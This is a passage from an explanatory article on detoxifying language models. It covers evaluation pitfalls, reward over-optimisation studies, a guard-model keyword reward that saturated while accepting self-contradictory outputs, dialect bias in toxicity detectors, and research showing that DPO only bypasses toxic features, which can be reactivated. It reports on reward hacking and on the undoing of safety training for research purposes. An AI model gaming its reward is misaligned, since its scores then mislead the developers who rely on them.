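| 4 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.79 |

These invented inputs were chosen to come close to the two published figures. They show that the number of samples could explain nearly the whole gap, though other differences probably contributed.

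The percentage reduction reported for a model also depends on the number of samples and on whether the measure is the expected maximum score or the average. If training cuts the share of toxic continuations from 4% to 2%, the expected maximum falls by 25% with four samples and by 31% with 25 samples, while the average falls by only 11%.

The choice of prompts also has a large effect. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2's average maximum toxicity was 0.44 with no prompt and 0.75 with toxic prompts.

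Cutting off a text after a fixed number of tokens can split a word, and Welbl and colleagues point out that the remaining fragment may look like a swearword and set off the detector. They also found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge a text, and that Perspective's scores matched people's judgements better on longer continuations. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 48 tokens.

Even scores in the same table can come from different versions of a detector. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022, but they copied the GPT-2 row from an earlier paper. Some of the fall from GPT-2's 0.527 to Quark's 0.196 could therefore come from changes to Perspective.

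A fair comparison requires generating and scoring new texts from every model, including the starting model, with the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and detector version.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model or detector only approximates what people want. If training pushes its score up far enough, the quality it is supposed to measure may stop improving and then decline, which researchers call over-optimisation.

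Human ratings are too expensive for measuring over-optimisation in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label which response in each pair was better, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they trained a policy with PPO on a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score as well.

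The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gain in gold score approximately followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. It falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and disappears at around 150.

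Random errors in the proxy would explain why true quality rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality, with variance 1, plus independent noise, with variance 0.25, and both are normally distributed. On average, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of any gain in the proxy's score is then real, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution. For example, training may lead the policy to unusual texts that the proxy badly overrates.

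Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty still helps prevent gibberish, as Faal and colleagues found with GPT-2.

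Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality, as judged by GPT-4's preferences, rises and then falls in the same way with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for response length did not prevent this.

More recent work asks how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

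$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 12.6, so the achievable gain grows by only 17%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so their formula may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

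None of these studies measured toxicity. Detoxification may be less prone to over-optimisation because removing the rejected texts usually requires only a small KL divergence, as shown earlier. A much larger divergence suggests that training has changed other things too.

A developer can recognise over-optimisation when the training reward keeps rising while a second detector's score levels off or gets worse. Saving copies of the policy during training lets the developer go back to the best one. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have kept the whole gain, but finding the peak required the gold model. If the second detector is imperfect, the developer may choose a copy partly because that detector overrates it, so the final evaluation needs human ratings or a third detector.

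### A reward that saturated in six steps

A crude reward can fail almost immediately. Huang and colleagues trained a guard model, GuardAdvisor, to label a user's request as harmful or harmless and explain why. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it using GRPO, with a reward based on how many keywords its output shared with a reference answer. The reward came close to its maximum of 1.0 within six steps.

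An output could earn a high reward even when it contradicted itself. In one example, the request was for places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking ages. The output first called this harmless, then explained at length why it was harmful.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword reward with a language model as judge. The judge gives 1 only if the output contains exactly one label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference answer. Otherwise it gives 0. The judge's reward rose more slowly than the keyword reward, and it rejects contradictory outputs like the one above. The experiment shows that the keyword reward was too easy to satisfy, but it doesn't measure how much this harmed the trained model, because Huang and colleagues did not compare the finished models that the two rewards would produce.

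They found a second failure that could not be detected from the training reward. When the harmless examples for reinforcement learning came from the same datasets as those for fine-tuning, the reward was nearly perfect, but the model wrongly flagged more harmless requests in testing. They added harmless examples from datasets not used in fine-tuning.

| Training | Correct on harmless requests | Correct on harmful requests |
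|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

The new data fixed most of the errors on harmless requests, which had shown up in tests on prompts from another source. But testing on both harmless and harmful requests showed that the fix also made the model miss more harmful ones, 14% compared with 2% after fine-tuning.

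### Text by and about minority groups

Detectors flag some harmless text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. A language model trained with such a detector can lose the ability to write or understand text like this.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the errors to the detectors' training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect sometimes mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so comments labelled toxic often contain the names of these groups. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and the word "Muslim" appears in 5% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones. Then 53% of the comments that contain the word are toxic, and a detector that relied on this word alone would flag all of them.

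Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium: fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. For the first three, they measured the changed model's perplexity on harmless tweets written by people. This measures how well the model predicts human text, not how fluent its own output is.

PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on tweets in white-aligned English (the English that white Americans typically use) and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gaps. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on matching tweets in white-aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

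Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Quality was consistently lower for African American English, and all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Raters chose GeDi's text for its relevance to the topic only half as often on African American English prompts as on the others.

Welbl and colleagues found similar losses in models trained on filtered web pages. They also prompted the models with tweets in both dialects and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. The first two rows of the table give the chance that Perspective classifies at least one continuation of a prompt as toxic, and the last two give the average human rating, from 0 to 1.

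| Measure and model | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, all pages | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered pages | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human rating, all pages | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human rating, filtered pages | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave higher toxicity scores after prompts in African American English, with and without filtering. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects, given their standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. A developer who trusted Perspective might therefore train harder on these prompts and make the loss worse.

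False positives also made up a larger share of the high scores as detoxification became stronger. With the strongest methods, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the filtered model's texts with scores above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

This failure may raise the training loss only slightly. Suppose a policy becomes ten times less likely to write any text about a certain group, but otherwise writes as before. The log-probability of such a text falls by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by only 0.023, which increases perplexity by about 2%. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this result for filters that pick among a model's outputs. A small loss gap therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is evidence of it. A more reliable check is to count how often the policy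 mentions each group in its own samples and compare that with the reference model's rate.

A less biased detector might solve the problem, but neither team tested this. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation, as well as training methods that discount misleading correlations, though they note that existing methods for doing this were far from perfect. Before training the language model, a developer can at least score matched sentences in both dialects and reject a detector that scores them differently.

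Recent detectors still have similar faults. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators and found that one text filter raised the toxicity scores of harmless prompts in African American English by 0.62. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed harmful prompts in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American English and often gave them lower scores.

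It is less clear that safety training still harms current chatbots in this way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version. The uncensored model wrote even simpler explanations in response to African American English, with readability scores 11% higher, so the safeguards may have reduced the difference between dialects. But readability is weak evidence of whether a model avoids certain groups or subjects. None of these newer studies tested a model before and after training on a toxicity detector.

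### What training changes inside the model

A model that no longer writes toxic text may still be able to produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO.

Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the vector $x$ that represents the text so far:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

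Each $v_i$ makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The matching $k_i$ determines when this happens, because the activation $m_i$ is large if $x$ points in the direction of $k_i$ and close to zero if it points away. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal vectors, then found the 128 vectors $v_i$ most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. Many of these vectors made swearwords or insults more likely.

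The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, with the toxic ones generated by PPLM. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the average toxicity of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Yet training had hardly changed the weights, and the toxic vectors were still there. Small changes across the layers had shifted $x$ just enough to activate those vectors less. If one vector adds 0.5 to a swearword's logit for each unit of activation, an activation of 3 multiplies the odds of the swearword by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If training shifts $x$ so that the activation is zero, the vector has no effect, but another shift can reactivate it. Lee and colleagues reactivated the toxic vectors and made the model write toxic text again.

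A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), corrects part of this account. It took several models from before DPO and set only their toxic vectors to the activations those vectors have after DPO. This reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, so most of the effect comes from other parts of the network. The finding changes the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic text, but does not show that DPO removes the ability to write it.

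If toxicity returns quickly under hostile prompts or after a little further training, that is a sign that the model's ability to produce it was only bypassed. A developer can test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the policy on a small set of toxic texts and counting the updates it takes to return to its earlier level of toxicity. It is also useful to test fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safety training too. The warning tags that Maini and colleagues used in pretraining gave some protection against this weakening.

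*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to remove a language model's ability to produce toxic text. Its method trains the model against a second network that classifies each token's internal vector as coming from toxic or harmless text. The language model learns to make the two kinds of vector indistinguishable. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. The paper reports that the change withstands retraining and adaptive attacks better than changes made by methods that adjust only the output. Ordinary toxicity scores cannot confirm this, because a model that only bypasses its toxic vectors can score just as well until it is attacked or retrained.
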